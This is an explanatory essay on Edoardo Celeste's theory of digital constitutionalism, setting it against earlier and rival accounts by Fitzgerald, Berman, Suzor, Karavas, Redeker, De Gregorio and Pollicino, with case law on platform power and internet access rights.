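# Edoardo Celeste's theory of digital constitutionalism and the debate around it

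## What did "digital constitutionalism" mean before Celeste?

Legal scholars use the term "digital constitutionalism" for efforts to apply the ideas behind constitutions to a society that depends on digital technology. Constitutionalism holds that fundamental rules must limit power and protect rights. It arose in the late eighteenth century in opposition to absolute monarchy, and it now also includes democracy, human rights and the rule of law. For about twenty years, scholars did not agree on what the word "digital" added to it.

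Edoardo Celeste, who tried to settle the meaning of "digital constitutionalism", is Associate Professor of Law, Technology and Innovation at Dublin City University. His staff page, Dublin City University's *Edoardo Celeste*, lists his field as EU and comparative digital law. He published his main theoretical article on the subject, *Digital constitutionalism* (Celeste, 2019), while he was a doctoral student at University College Dublin. In it, he reviewed earlier uses of the phrase, found that they conflicted, and proposed reserving it for the values that guide legal responses to digital technology.

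Celeste (2018) recalls in *What is digital constitutionalism?* that he needed a shorthand for his thesis after "repeated failures in elevator pitches". He found "digital constitutionalism" already in use in communication studies, political science and some branches of law, with meanings that at first looked incompatible, and he noticed that nobody had written an account from constitutional law. He was then a fellow at the Humboldt Institute for Internet and Society in Berlin, which published his first attempt as a discussion paper, *Digital Constitutionalism* (Celeste, 2018). The 2019 article expands and refines that paper.

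### Why constitutional rights stop short of platforms

Constitutional rights traditionally bind the state. If a government bans a newspaper or opens people's letters, those affected can go to court and invoke freedom of expression or privacy. Private companies have no such direct duty, so the state has to make them respect people's rights. According to Celeste, constitutions developed to restrain the state because it was the dominant power. Online platforms fit this scheme badly. They decide who may speak to enormous numbers of people and on what terms, and they hold those people's personal data. Celeste concedes that companies violated rights long before the Internet, but he thinks violations become more likely when a few firms control so much of everyday life.

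Platforms also have an unusual means of control in their software. Berman (2000), in *Cyberspace and the State Action Debate*, compares it to a wall that a town builds to keep cars out of a public park, instead of passing a law and hiring police. If America Online, one of the big Internet providers of the time, disliked what a user wrote in its chatrooms, it could cut off the user's access, even if the First Amendment would have protected the words against the government.

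American law makes this gap explicit through the state action doctrine, which goes back to a Supreme Court decision of 1883. Most commands in the US Constitution apply only to government bodies; the Fourteenth Amendment, for example, begins its prohibitions with "No state shall". A public housing authority therefore may not turn away Black tenants, but the Constitution does not restrict whom a private person admits to a home. In 1968 the Supreme Court extended First Amendment protection to peaceful protest in a privately owned shopping mall, but it backed away from that position in the 1970s. Courts have continued to apply the doctrine online. In 1996 a sender of junk e-mail complained that America Online was violating the First Amendment by acting against the sender's messages. A federal court rejected the constitutional claim because America Online was not the state.

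German law leaves more room for fundamental rights to influence relations between private parties, through *Drittwirkung* (literally "third-party effect", often called "horizontal effect" in English). In the direct version, one private party relies on a constitutional right against another. In the indirect version, judges decide the case under ordinary private law but must interpret its rules in the light of constitutional values. Berman notes a similar but informal influence in American law. Neither German version guarantees that a platform user wins. LG Koblenz's *Hassrede in sozialen Medien* (2020), a regional court judgment on hate speech, sets out reasoning under which a platform's terms survive a free-expression challenge because the platform has its own "virtual house right", which must be weighed against the user's right.

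### Private law, the Constitution, or one through the other

The first writers on the problem all looked to state law for a remedy, though to different parts of it. Brian Fitzgerald, an Australian legal scholar writing in 1999 and 2000, argued that software engineers partly shape how people talk and who they can be online, so the law that mediates power between people has to govern code too. His "informational constitutionalism" relied on intellectual property, contract, competition and privacy law. Companies would continue to regulate themselves through their software, within limits set by these laws. Yilma (2025), in *Reimagining digital constitutionalism*, observes that Fitzgerald left state power aside partly because existing constitutional law already restrained it.

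Celeste objects on practical grounds. A state may struggle to bring a foreign company under its jurisdiction, and when it succeeds, its law may conflict with the law of other states where the same service runs. His example of the first difficulty is the *Google Spain* case of 2014. The example is slightly awkward, because the EU's Court of Justice eventually applied European data protection law to the American company, which shows that a determined court can overcome the difficulty.

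Berman wanted to apply the Constitution itself to private conduct. Other American critics of the state action doctrine had argued that "private" power is never really private, because property and contract depend on the state to enforce them. Berman thought this argument might well be correct but would persuade almost nobody. He instead asked what a country gains when its courts test private conduct against constitutional norms, an approach he called "constitutive constitutionalism". In his view, constitutional cases let courts articulate shared values and push the public to argue about principle, and courts sometimes handle divisive questions better than legislatures do. If the court in the junk e-mail case had reached the merits, it would have had to ask whether America Online controlled access to information so tightly that it should carry everyone's messages, as a telephone company does,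 or whether its own speech rights allowed it to choose which messages to carry. The sender might still have lost. Berman offered no test for when the Constitution should apply, and he did not want every legal dispute to become a constitutional one.

Celeste reads Berman as denying that ordinary law can serve a constitutional function, and replies that ordinary law can embody constitutional values. The reply is sound, but Berman had already granted most of this. Near the end of his article, he points out that constitutional principles shaped the statutes against race discrimination by private parties, as well as labour law and a good deal of judge-made law. His case for the Constitution rests on the quality of the public argument it produces, which Celeste's objection does not address.

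Nicolas Suzor joined the two approaches. In his 2010 doctoral thesis at Queensland University of Technology, which Fitzgerald supervised, he gave the name "digital constitutionalism" to "a project which seeks to articulate a set of limits on private power". Yilma credits him with coining the term, though it appears only four times in the thesis. Suzor's subject was virtual communities, in which he included everything from social media to chat rooms. The terms that users accept when they join such a community form a contract. Suzor treated those terms as the community's law, and the limits that contract law places on them as its constitutional principles.

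Constitutional law then provides a standard for judging whether a platform's self-regulation respects the values of the state, and it guides judges as they develop contract law. Suzor drew on the English jurist A. V. Dicey's argument that private law had protected the rule of law in Britain without a written constitution. He also considered letting users govern platforms jointly with the owners, but concluded that such attempts had mostly failed. He cited Wikipedia as a success and Facebook's effort to involve users in revising its terms as a failure.

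A recent German ruling looks much like the mechanism Suzor described. In *Mangels Anhörung unwirksame Löschung von Beiträgen in sozialen Netzwerken* (2026), the Munich appeal court (OLG München) held that a social network's terms on deleting posts and blocking users are void if they include no binding procedure for hearing the user concerned. The court used the Civil Code's provision on unfair standard terms to enforce the right to a hearing, a classic demand of the rule of law.

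Celeste repeats his jurisdictional objection against Suzor, arguing that state law, whether constitutional or ordinary, follows criteria made for the physical world and fits poorly with services that cross borders. The Munich ruling suggests that contract law can still reach a platform's terms, though only one country at a time. Celeste's review also addresses Suzor's 2010 position, which Suzor later revised. By the September 2016 draft of *Digital constitutionalism* (Suzor, 2016), he had concluded that the familiar tools of contract law could not adequately express people's complaints about platforms. He proposed to judge platforms directly by rule-of-law values such as transparency, predictability and procedural fairness. In his 2019 book *Lawless*, he keeps the phrase "digital constitutionalism" and explains that it is needed because traditional constitutionalism concentrates on the state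 and is poorly suited to private decision-makers.

### The Bonn chat room

Vagias Karavas published a chapter on virtual worlds in 2010, the year of Suzor's thesis, and used "digital constitutionalism" in a quite different sense from Suzor's. His evidence was a judgment of the regional court in Bonn of 16 November 1999 about someone whom a chat operator wanted to exclude.

Karl-Heinz Ladeur, a Hamburg professor of public law, gives the fullest account in *Legal Questions of Excluding Participants from Internet Discussion Groups*. He reports that the user had joined with a pseudonym and a password, visited often, and got into fierce quarrels in which others also took part. The operator withdrew access, but the user got around the technical barriers and kept chatting, so the operator asked the court for a temporary order to keep the user out.

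The court refused. It accepted that the operator had something like a householder's right over the chat room and could in principle exclude people. But the operator had opened the room to the public, and the judges drew on the case law on shops, under which a shopkeeper who invites everyone in may not throw out a particular customer without an objective reason, such as disruption of the business. Withdrawing an invitation arbitrarily is contradictory conduct, which the general duty of good faith in section 242 of the German Civil Code forbids. The user's behaviour was within the ordinary range for a chat room, and the operator's complaints were too vague to show otherwise.

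Celeste instead says that the judges ordered the user's reinstatement because the owner had set no rules beforehand. In Ladeur's more detailed account, the operator asked for an order and did not get it. Either way, the operator could not shut the user out. The parties settled on appeal in Cologne. The appeal court, deciding only on costs, agreed that the operator had a virtual house right and added that the operator could have set binding conditions of use, including a ban on insults.

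As Celeste and Ladeur describe it, the Bonn court's reasoning did not involve freedom of expression, though a German court could easily have brought it in through *Drittwirkung*. Karavas argued that by leaving it out, the judges implicitly admitted that the state could not give cyberspace a constitution, and were helping one to grow from below, out of society. He called this incremental process digital constitutionalism.

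His reading is based on the German legal theorist Gunther Teubner's theory of societal constitutionalism. Teubner holds that constitutional norms need not come from the state. Modern society consists of sectors that largely run themselves, and each develops its own rules. Some of these rules work like a constitution for the sector, setting out who may make decisions and what those people may not do to everyone else. Courts and legislatures gradually give such rules legal force, and the law in turn influences the sector. For example, users of a chat forum might develop a sense of acceptable behaviour, the operator might write it into the conditions of use, and a court might then enforce it against both sides.

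Parts of the Bonn case fit Karavas's reading. The judges took their standard, ordinary chat behaviour, from the practice of the people in the room, and the Cologne court's advice to write proper conditions of use also fits. Ladeur, who found some of the reasoning unconvincing, also noted that "Chatiquette" might have formed through self-organised communication among participants. But Karavas has to attribute to the judges a purpose they never expressed. They relied on a section of the state's civil code and an analogy with shops. Suzor could use the same judgment just as well, as an example of private law protecting a user's freedom to speak from interference by an owner. Celeste calls Suzor and Karavas two sides of the same coin. Both accept that platforms and their users make rules of their own, but Suzor wants the state's values to guide the process, while Karavas thinks society can manage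 it alone. Celeste raises no separate objection to Karavas.

### Two disagreements

Celeste drew two open questions from this literature. One was whose power digital constitutionalism should limit. Fitzgerald, Berman, Suzor and Karavas all wrote about private power. In 2015, Lex Gill, Dennis Redeker and Urs Gasser applied the phrase to Internet bills of rights, which are declarations of rights for the digital world, usually without legal force. They had in mind the power of states, and added companies only in 2018. The disagreement is milder than it looks, because, as Celeste admits in a footnote, the first four were writing about companies and would not necessarily leave governments out.

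They disagree more deeply on the other question, which instrument should do the limiting. A lawyer who follows Fitzgerald drafts a competition statute, and one who follows Berman brings a constitutional claim. Someone persuaded by Karavas might well advise both to leave the chatters alone for a while and see what rules emerge. Celeste saw in this sequence a "progressive twilight" of the state, with societal sectors gaining what it lost. As long as "digital constitutionalism" named an instrument, each writer who preferred a different instrument gave the phrase a different meaning. Celeste avoided this problem by denying that the phrase named an instrument.

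## How does Celeste's theory work?

In the 2019 article, Celeste defines digital constitutionalism as an "ideology that adapts the values of contemporary constitutionalism" to a society shaped by digital technology. By "ideology" he means a structured set of values and ideals, without Marx's suggestion that the people who hold it are deceiving themselves. In a longer version of the definition, he adds that the purpose of these values is to secure norms that protect fundamental rights and balance powers in the digital environment.

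### A balance and what upsets it

Celeste's argument for this definition begins with constitutional equilibrium, his term for the "ideal condition" that results when a legal order applies its constitutional norms. In that condition, people's fundamental rights are protected and no one holds unchecked power. The word "ideal" is a little odd, since applying norms usually produces something less than ideal. In his later book on Internet bills of rights, Celeste distinguishes the condition that constitutional norms describe on paper from the one that results when a community applies them in normal times. He compares the second to the view over the Bay of Naples, which looks calm but will eventually be changed by the volcanic system beneath the bay.

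In *Conceptual Approaches to Digital Constitutionalism* (2025), Celeste moves further from the original wording and uses "equilibrium" to mean a match between constitutional norms and a society's problems. This version is much easier to defend because it requires showing only that constitutional law had rules for the problems of 1980, not that states protected rights well then.

According to the 2019 article, digital technology alters the equilibrium in three ways, and lawmakers, courts and others respond to each with a matching type of norm. Celeste calls these new or amended rules "normative counteractions". They are meant to restore a relative equilibrium.

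One alteration is that digital technology gives people more ways to exercise any right that depends on exchanging information, from free speech and assembly to running a business. This improvement also counts as a disturbance because, as Celeste explains in the book, once people need a technology to exercise a right, its cost or a legal obstacle to using it can deprive them of the right in practice. Older constitutions could not have provided for this problem. Celeste's example of a matching norm is a right to Internet access.

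Technology also multiplies threats to rights. People can defame or bully others in front of a far larger audience, and whoever controls the network can block a message, read it, or record who sent it and when. Blocking mainly endangers freedom of expression and association, while reading and recording endanger privacy and personal data. Celeste gives the example of data protection law, which emerged after computers made it possible, from the 1960s, to build large databases and move their contents easily.

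The remaining alteration is a shift of power. Celeste defines power as the ability to direct someone else's behaviour, and he argues that the companies that make and run digital technology now hold it alongside states, although the existing checks were designed for states. To illustrate the response to this shift, he cites French, Italian and EU rules that require public bodies to publish information online or give people access to documents. These rules help citizens watch the state, but they do not limit the power of Google and Facebook. Later in the article he does put rules about a company's power under this heading, but Facebook wrote them for itself. They promised transparency and let users take part in changing its terms.

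The mismatch is fairly easy to fix. In *Constitutionalism in the Digital Age* (2020), Celeste describes data protection law as a limit on both public and private control over people's data. He also expands the shift he described in 2019 to include the growing power of states, which can use digital technology to watch their citizens. The transparency rules then respond to this growth in state power, and data protection law supplies the missing restraint on companies.

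### Values, norms and the process between them

Celeste explains these responses through digital constitutionalism. Its values both require people to respond when technology upsets the equilibrium and supply the principles that guide the response. He uses a separate term, "constitutionalisation of the digital environment", for the work of producing the new norms.

In his 2018 blog post, Celeste illustrates the distinction with a law that protects Internet users. The law is an output of constitutionalisation, the process that led to it, while digital constitutionalism is the set of values behind the law's adoption. In 2020, Celeste points out that the ending "-isation" indicates a process, while "-ism" indicates a body of thought, as in liberalism.

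In Celeste's theory, norms are the reaction to an imbalance caused by digital technology, and digital constitutionalism is the set of values that motivates and guides that reaction. People often wrongly summarise the theory by saying that digital constitutionalism is itself the reaction. Celeste had already written in the abstract of his 2018 discussion paper that the concept "does not identify the normative responses". He has occasionally encouraged the confusion himself. In the 2020 paper, he writes of "achieving" a digital constitutionalism, which is an odd verb to use for a set of values.

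The distinction lets Celeste treat all the instruments that earlier writers favoured, from Fitzgerald's statutes to Karavas's home-grown rules, as products of the same values. But the definition doesn't help determine which of them would work best against a particular platform.

Celeste also holds that constitutionalisation starts when people first work out constitutional principles, even if no legislature or court has adopted them. A declaration drafted by a few activists can therefore belong to the same process as a constitutional amendment. Here he disagrees with Claudia Padovani and Mauro Santaniello, who argued in 2018 that Internet bills of rights are a precondition for constitutionalising the Internet but not evidence that it is already happening.

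### What the word "digital" adds

In Celeste's view, the word "digital" in "digital constitutionalism" describes where constitutionalism is applied, as "global" does in "global constitutionalism". He calls the word "adverbial" for this reason. He spends much of the 2020 paper arguing that the term does not mean a constitutionalism with new, digital values, whereas "democratic constitutionalism" does mean one that has taken on a new value, democracy.

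Celeste likens constitutionalism to an onion, with basic values at the centre and more specific principles forming around them as society changes. It has grown before, for example when it took in democracy and individual rights. Digital constitutionalism adds an outer layer and leaves the centre unchanged. A "not" is evidently missing from the freely available manuscript of the 2019 article, where digital constitutionalism is said to "denote a new stage" of constitutionalism. The text goes on to call it "rather one of its recent directions", and in 2025 Celeste wrote that it is not a new form of constitutionalism.

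Private power is the difficult case for Celeste's theory. Constitutionalism used to bind governments and now binds companies as well, which arguably changes more than its scope. Celeste acknowledges that this is an innovation but denies that it is a revolution. He argues that companies can violate human dignity just as governments can, and that the purpose of constitutionalism is still to protect it. His reply works only if one can separate that purpose from the state.

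### From the state to any power

Celeste makes that separation using a two-step method borrowed from Teubner. In the first step, generalisation, he considers constitutionalism apart from the setting in which it arose and identifies its functions. These are protecting fundamental rights and balancing powers, both of which he had already built into his concept of equilibrium. In the second step, re-specification, he works out what those functions require in a new setting. Online, both governments and companies can affect whether people enjoy their rights, so protecting those rights requires limiting both.

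The right to a hearing shows how this might work. In its original setting, a public authority must hear people before it penalises them. In general terms, anyone with the power to impose a serious disadvantage should listen to the person affected. For a social network, this becomes a duty to hear users whose posts the network deletes or whose accounts it blocks. The Munich appeal court required roughly this in 2026, through contract law.

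Most of the argument depends on the first step, because deciding what constitutionalism was for largely determines what it will require of companies. Celeste counts democracy among the foundational values of contemporary constitutionalism, yet neither of his two functions is self-government. Someone who thinks the essential job of a constitution is to let a people authorise its rulers would generalise differently, and would find it much harder to re-specify the result for a company whose users elect nobody. Celeste cites other scholars for his two functions, chiefly the international lawyer Anne Peters, but he does not explain why democracy is missing from them.

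### One right at several levels

Since Celeste does not limit constitutionalism to the state, the responses can also come from outside it. The 2019 article ends with a map that sorts them by who makes them and in what form. Celeste wants to show that his definition can accommodate all the instruments earlier writers had chosen and some they had left out, but he does not claim that the map is complete. The right to Internet access appears at every level.

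At the national level, Greece added a right to participate in the information society to its constitution in 2001, as Article 5A. Brazil instead passed a statute, the Marco Civil da Internet of 2014, which Celeste counts as ordinary law with constitutional value.

In France the right came from the Conseil constitutionnel, the court that reviews whether laws are constitutional. It was reviewing a law meant to stop illegal downloading. The law's terms, reproduced in the court's *Decision no. 2009-580 DC of 10 June 2009* (2009), allowed a committee to suspend a subscriber's Internet access for between two months and a year. The judges found that this violated the freedom of expression in the Declaration of 1789. They held that this freedom "includes the freedom of access to such services" because people now rely so much on the Internet to take part in democratic life (translation from *Internet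 Piracy and the European Political and Legal Orders*). Marino (2009), in *Le droit d'accès à internet, nouveau droit fondamental*, calls this technique annexation and compares it to a set of Russian dolls, with the old freedom enclosing the new one.

The next level consists of regional and international organisations. In *Cengiz and Others v. Turkey* (2015), a case about the blocking of YouTube, the European Court of Human Rights recognised the Internet as one of the main ways people exercise freedom of expression. Celeste also includes the 2006 UN disability convention, which covers access to information and communications technology for people with disabilities.

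Celeste's examples from outside the state are a civil society charter, *The 10 Internet Rights & Principles*, and the terms of private companies. Facebook's Principles, for example, included a right to use the platform without discrimination. In the 2025 chapter, Celeste notes that the document used "every person", which echoes the wording of constitutions.

These texts differ more than their shared place on the map suggests. The French ruling protects people from having their connection cut off, but it does not oblige anyone to provide one. The Strasbourg court described how important the Internet is to an existing right. Facebook made a promise about its own service. Celeste classes them all as norms which recognise that technology has widened the exercise of existing rights. That is accurate, but too general to establish what a Brazilian without a connection or an American with a blocked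 account is entitled to.

Facebook is a particularly difficult case for the map, because only a few months earlier Celeste (2018), in *Terms of service and bills of rights*, had concluded that social media companies' terms do not currently play a constitutionalising role, though he thought they might aspire to one. The two positions are compatible because Celeste defines the map's categories by what a norm aims to do, whether or not it succeeds, but a reader could easily mistake the map for a list of norms that have succeeded. His critics have also pressed the question of whether companies' constitutional language is only for show.

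Celeste's least obvious example concerns domain names. ICANN, the organisation that coordinates the Internet's system of names and addresses, has a procedure under which arbitrators decide disputes over who may use a name. Karavas and Teubner examined some of these decisions in a 2005 article called "www.CompanyNameSucks.com", and found that the arbitrators had protected freedom of expression. Celeste stresses that they took an internationally recognised principle and adapted it to domain names without directly relying on any state's constitution. Redeker, Gill and Gasser had left such material out of their own survey because it concerns the rules of a single organisation. Celeste replies that a decision which directly protects a fundamental right has a constitutional character wherever it comes from. Of all his examples, this is the best evidence that constitutional norms can develop outside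 the state, because the arbitrators used the principle to decide real disputes.

Celeste compares the whole process to a large construction site where several contractors work at once without a single architect. He believes that they are building the same thing and that each makes up for the shortcomings of the others. The 2019 map does not establish this, because it places the Greek, French and Brazilian texts side by side without tracing any influence between them. In the 2025 chapter, Celeste offers some evidence of a connection by noting that Internet bills of rights and company rules borrow the style of constitutions, with preambles and a collective "we". This shows that the people who wrote these documents had constitutions in mind, but not that legislators or judges were reading the documents.

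### Why should a response arise?

Celeste reasons that because constitutionalism has always sought to protect rights and balance powers, it requires an attempt to restore equilibrium after any disturbance, including one caused by technology. He compares this to Newton's third law of motion, under which every action has an equal and opposite reaction.

The comparison with Newton's law is a poor one because people can ignore an imperative, whereas the law describes what happens regardless of what anyone wants. The law also doesn't describe a return to balance, since a push and its counter-push occur at the same moment and the bodies involved may fly apart. Le Chatelier's principle in chemistry is a closer parallel, as it holds that a system in equilibrium responds to a disturbance by partly offsetting it. Taken seriously, the analogy with Newton suggests that constitutional responses arrive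 automatically, which nothing else in the article supports.

Celeste's historical comparison builds on the work of the Italian philosopher Norberto Bobbio, who argued that human rights arose from the need to defend freedoms against existing powers. Religious freedom emerged in response to the wars of religion, and civil liberties in response to absolute monarchy. In his book, Celeste extends this pattern by linking later rights to technological and scientific change. For example, industrialisation led to workers' rights, and research on how humans use the Earth contributed to the emerging right to a healthy environment.

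Bobbio's history makes it plausible that new threats can produce new rights. But Bobbio starts with rights that people won and looks back for the threats behind them. Testing whether threats generally produce rights would also require counting the threats that produced none. The wars of religion began in the sixteenth century, and many Europeans still lacked religious freedom long afterwards. An account that allows for such long delays cannot predict what the digital revolution will bring in the next few decades.

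Celeste does not make clear how much he means to explain. In the 2019 article, he presents the concept as a way to understand why the responses are emerging, though he calls his answer tentative. In the blog post, he describes the idea as "not purely descriptive" and gives it a "programmatic value", in that people who want to keep their democratic guarantees need to react. This programme is coherent, since anyone who accepts constitutional values and agrees that technology is undermining them has a reason to support new norms. However, having that reason does not explain why people actually responded.

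Values could be part of such an explanation if particular people held them and acted on them, which researchers can check. The French case fits the theory well, because the judges based their stated reasons on the Declaration of 1789. Other cases are more mixed. The full title of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, which Celeste cites as a counteraction, mentions the free movement of personal data as well as the protection of individuals, so commercial aims also played a part. Celeste himself accepts that platforms adopt constitutional language partly for marketing.

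It is harder to say what would count against the theory as a whole. Long inaction in the face of an obvious threat should, but because constitutionalisation begins with the first discussion of principles, a single declaration by a campaign group would show that a response was under way. Responses that make matters worse should also count against the theory. In his book, Celeste describes how intelligence services moved from watching selected suspects to mass surveillance after the attacks of 11 September 2001, with digital technology as a key factor. Governments were reacting to events, and their reaction increased the imbalance of power. The theory can treat this as another disturbance yet to be counteracted, but then only favourable reactions count as responses.

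The French downloading law shows why this sorting matters. The legislature was also responding to digital technology, which had made copying easy, and it was protecting copyright, a form of property, which French constitutional law also protects. Under Celeste's categories, the law could appear on the map as a norm against a new threat to a right, beside the ruling that struck down its main penalty. The theory classifies both as constitutional responses but does not indicate which should prevail.

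Terzis (2024), in *Against Digital Constitutionalism*, offers a rival account of the cause, arguing that existing law helped bring about the present crisis. If property and contract law helped the platforms become powerful, then technology did not disturb a legal equilibrium from outside, and some of the rules Celeste hopes to restore to balance contributed to the disturbance.

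## How does his account differ from those of Redeker, Gill and Gasser, De Gregorio and Pollicino?

Celeste uses "digital constitutionalism" for a set of values. Lex Gill, Dennis Redeker and Urs Gasser use it for a group of documents, and Giovanni De Gregorio uses it largely for a period in the history of EU law. Oreste Pollicino asks whether judges are bringing digital constitutionalism about. These differences affect what each of them studies and can explain.

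### Thirty charters

In *Towards Digital Constitutionalism?* (2015), Gill, Redeker and Gasser studied thirty attempts to write a bill of rights for the Internet, dating from 1999 to 2015. They chose texts that put forward a fairly comprehensive set of rights, principles and governance norms. The texts varied widely in authorship and legal status, and included campaigners' statements, official positions of intergovernmental organisations and proposed laws. Gill, Redeker and Gasser used "digital constitutionalism" as an umbrella term for this "constellation of initiatives".

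They compared the documents' contents and analysed their vocabulary statistically. Celeste summarises the results in his book on Internet bills of rights. Many principles recurred, but the documents had not settled how digital rights relate to existing human rights law. Drafters often used open processes that included different kinds of participants. Over time they aimed their demands less at public institutions and more at companies, and their texts became narrower in subject, more national or regional, and more formal. Edward Snowden's revelations about mass surveillance influenced which principles they included.

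The 2018 version covers just over thirty documents, according to the abstract published by BIGSSS (2018), the Bremen graduate school where Redeker was a doctoral fellow. In that version, Redeker, Gill and Gasser also adopted Teubner's theory and treated the charters as an early stage in the growth of constitutional norms from society.

Celeste objected that Redeker, Gill and Gasser's 2015 paper was concerned only with public power. He had some grounds for this, since they described constitutionalism in terms of limits on the state. But their definition, which he later quoted in his book, refers to "limitations on the exercise of power on the Internet" without specifying whose power. They had also found that the charters increasingly addressed companies, so their evidence already extended beyond the state. In 2018 they explicitly included private corporations.

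Celeste also asked why the term should cover a charter but exclude a statute or judgment that limits the same company. This is a fair objection to a theory of digital constitutionalism, but a weaker one to a survey, which has to limit what it covers.

His other two objections concern how charters become law. Redeker, Gill and Gasser looked at whether a whole document acquired legal force, as they thought had happened with Brazil's Marco Civil. Celeste replied that a single norm can enter the law while the charter containing it remains non-binding. He compared this to fluid passing between porous materials that stay in place. He is surely right, but this makes a charter's influence harder to show, because a charter and a statute can contain the same idea without either having influenced the other.

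Finally, Celeste argued that the first stage of Teubner's process requires society to have agreed on particular norms, and that the large number of charters suggested it had not. He partly undermines this argument in his own book, where he reports a "shared consensus" among the charters that some Internet intermediaries should not be liable for what their users do. Agreement among charter writers is much narrower than agreement in society, but it shows that many documents can share a norm.

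### Constitutional anaemia

Celeste gathered a much larger collection for his book. Earlier scholars had mentioned 172 documents from 1986 to 2016, and a web search brought the total to almost 200. He included any text that set out rights and principles for the digital society, so the collection contains policy statements and discussion papers as well as charters.

He based most of his analysis on a smaller group of texts, which he chose for their resemblance to the Italian Declaration of Internet Rights of 2015. Stefano Rodotà, an Italian jurist who helped write the Declaration, had called for a comprehensive charter of Internet rights, written in constitutional language and drafted with many participants. Most of the texts come from civil society, and the Marco Civil is the only binding law among them.

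Celeste found that the charters treat some rights, such as freedom of expression, as applying online much as they do offline. They treat others, including privacy, non-discrimination and due process, as needing to be adapted to new conditions. The charters also propose newer rights, such as data protection and Internet access, and call for everyone with a stake in the Internet to help govern it.

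Celeste uses the charters to detect what he calls "constitutional anaemia", a serious mismatch between constitutional norms and social reality. Constitutions still contain sound principles, but people can no longer tell what those principles require in a digital setting. When a charter adapts an existing right, he takes this as a sign that the original rule no longer fits.

For example, the African Declaration on Internet Rights and Freedoms of 2014 calls for online intermediaries to follow international human rights standards when they make decisions about content, use transparent procedures and allow appeals. Constitutions commonly guarantee a fair procedure against public authorities, but they rarely cover a platform's decision to delete a user's post. On Celeste's reasoning, the declaration's demands expose this gap.

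The Delhi Declaration for a Just and Equitable Internet, also from 2014, is harder to interpret. It demands that search engines, e-mail and social networks be available to everyone as public goods. One could call the absence of such a rule constitutional anaemia, or see the demand as a political programme that many supporters of constitutional government would reject. Celeste describes Internet bills of rights as a "litmus test" of constitutional health, but a charter is direct evidence only of what its drafters want. Deciding which of their demands reveal a defect in the constitution requires a separate argument about what the constitution ought to contain.

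Celeste and Redeker's group disagree over terminology, but their accounts are close. Celeste adopts their description of the charters as a "proto-constitutional discourse" and differs mainly in reserving "digital constitutionalism" for the values underneath. He and Redeker later worked with Palladino on *Civil society's role in constitutionalising global content governance* (Palladino, Redeker and Celeste, 2025), which describes digital constitutionalism as a lens that "explores how fundamental rights can be embedded" in digital technologies. Here the term seems to mean a line of research, which differs from both Celeste's and Redeker's original definitions.

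### De Gregorio's three phases

De Gregorio, an Italian legal scholar, developed his account in a 2021 article on the EU and then in *Digital Constitutionalism in Europe* (2022). He describes the EU as "moving from neoliberal positions towards democratic shores". He gives a short version of this account in *How does digital constitutionalism reframe the discourse on rights and powers?* (2022).

In the phase of digital liberalism, EU lawmakers mainly wanted the digital economy to grow. They saw the Data Protection Directive of 1995 as a way to keep data moving freely within the internal market. In the e-Commerce Directive of 2000, they treated online intermediaries as neutral and generally exempted them from liability for what other people posted.

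De Gregorio calls the next phase judicial activism. The EU had adopted its Charter of Fundamental Rights in 2000, and the Court of Justice began to act much like a constitutional court. His leading example is the *Google Spain* judgment of 2014. A Spanish man wanted Google to stop listing old newspaper notices about his debts when people searched for his name. Because Google had not written the notices, the judges had to decide whether a search engine was a "controller", the directive's term for whoever determines why and how someone's personal data are processed.

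The judges held that it was. As Grozdanovski (2025) explains in *Digitalisation captured by constitutionalism*, a review of De Gregorio's book, they reasoned that a search engine could significantly affect people's rights to privacy and data protection, and that the directive was supposed to protect those rights completely. They used fundamental rights to interpret ordinary legislation, much as German judges do under indirect *Drittwirkung*.

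Judicial activism sometimes protected companies. In *Scarlet* (2011), the Court ruled that a national court could not order an Internet provider to filter all its customers' traffic, partly because this would have interfered with the provider's freedom to conduct its business.

In the current phase, which De Gregorio calls digital constitutionalism, legislators have taken the lead. His examples are the General Data Protection Regulation of 2016 and the Digital Services Act and Digital Markets Act of 2022. The Digital Services Act requires platforms to consider users' fundamental rights when enforcing their terms, and lets users challenge decisions about content.

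De Gregorio's phases overlap more than their names suggest. The Charter and the e-Commerce Directive both date from 2000, and the Digital Services Act keeps the older directive's basic exemption from liability. He is right that the emphasis changed, but the EU kept its liberal framework and added duties to it.

### What his account adds to Celeste's

De Gregorio goes further than Celeste in explaining where platforms' power comes from. He calls some of it "delegated". Lawmakers could not prosecute millions of people for illegal file sharing, so they relied on online providers to identify and block it. The General Data Protection Regulation likewise requires companies to assess the risks their own data processing poses to people's rights. He calls other power "autonomous", meaning that platforms write and enforce rules for their users, who have no say in them. The idea of delegated power partly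 answers Terzis's objection, since it means that the law helped to create the problem.

Celeste and De Gregorio agree that digital technology does not call for a new set of constitutional values. Grozdanovski reads De Gregorio as updating existing constitutional doctrine, breaking with tradition on who holds power but continuing it on democracy and fundamental rights. That position is close to Celeste's. They differ on whether digital constitutionalism is a new stage of constitutionalism. De Gregorio defines the term broadly, as "an expression of different constitutional approaches to digital technologies", but also uses it for the EU's current phase, while Celeste denies that it marks a new stage.

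De Gregorio is also more willing than Celeste to choose between remedies. He considers letting users invoke fundamental rights directly against platforms in national courts, but worries that this would restrict the platforms' freedom to conduct business too severely. He prefers rules on transparency, proportionality and human involvement in content moderation, and a ban on requiring platforms to monitor everything. In an otherwise very favourable review, Grozdanovski leaves open whether human involvement improves decisions.

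Celeste and De Gregorio differ most in how they explain change. De Gregorio identifies which institutions acted and in what order, so historians can check his account. He also compares the EU with the United States, where, he notes, federal law protects platforms from liability when they moderate content and constitutional thinking treats them as vehicles for free speech. His broad definition easily accommodates such different responses to the same technology, but they are awkward for Celeste, who holds that constitutionalism requires an attempt to restore the balance after technology upsets it. Celeste could reply that the American response is late or is coming from somewhere other than Congress. But if Americans are following a different understanding of free speech, "contemporary constitutionalism" is less of a single set of values than his theory assumes.

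### Pollicino and the judges

Pollicino, a constitutional lawyer at Bocconi University in Milan, focuses on the courts in his 2021 book *Judicial Protection of Fundamental Rights on the Internet: A Road Towards Digital Constitutionalism?* Celeste describes the book as a comprehensive reading of recent Court of Justice case law that highlights the Court's importance for digital rights.

De Gregorio discusses the same judges, but treats their rulings as a step towards legislation. Pollicino's focus on them highlights how courts can settle questions that legislatures often leave open, because judges have to decide the dispute in front of them even if nobody has written a suitable rule. The directive at issue in *Google Spain* was adopted three years before Google was founded, and the Court still had to work out how it applied to a search engine.

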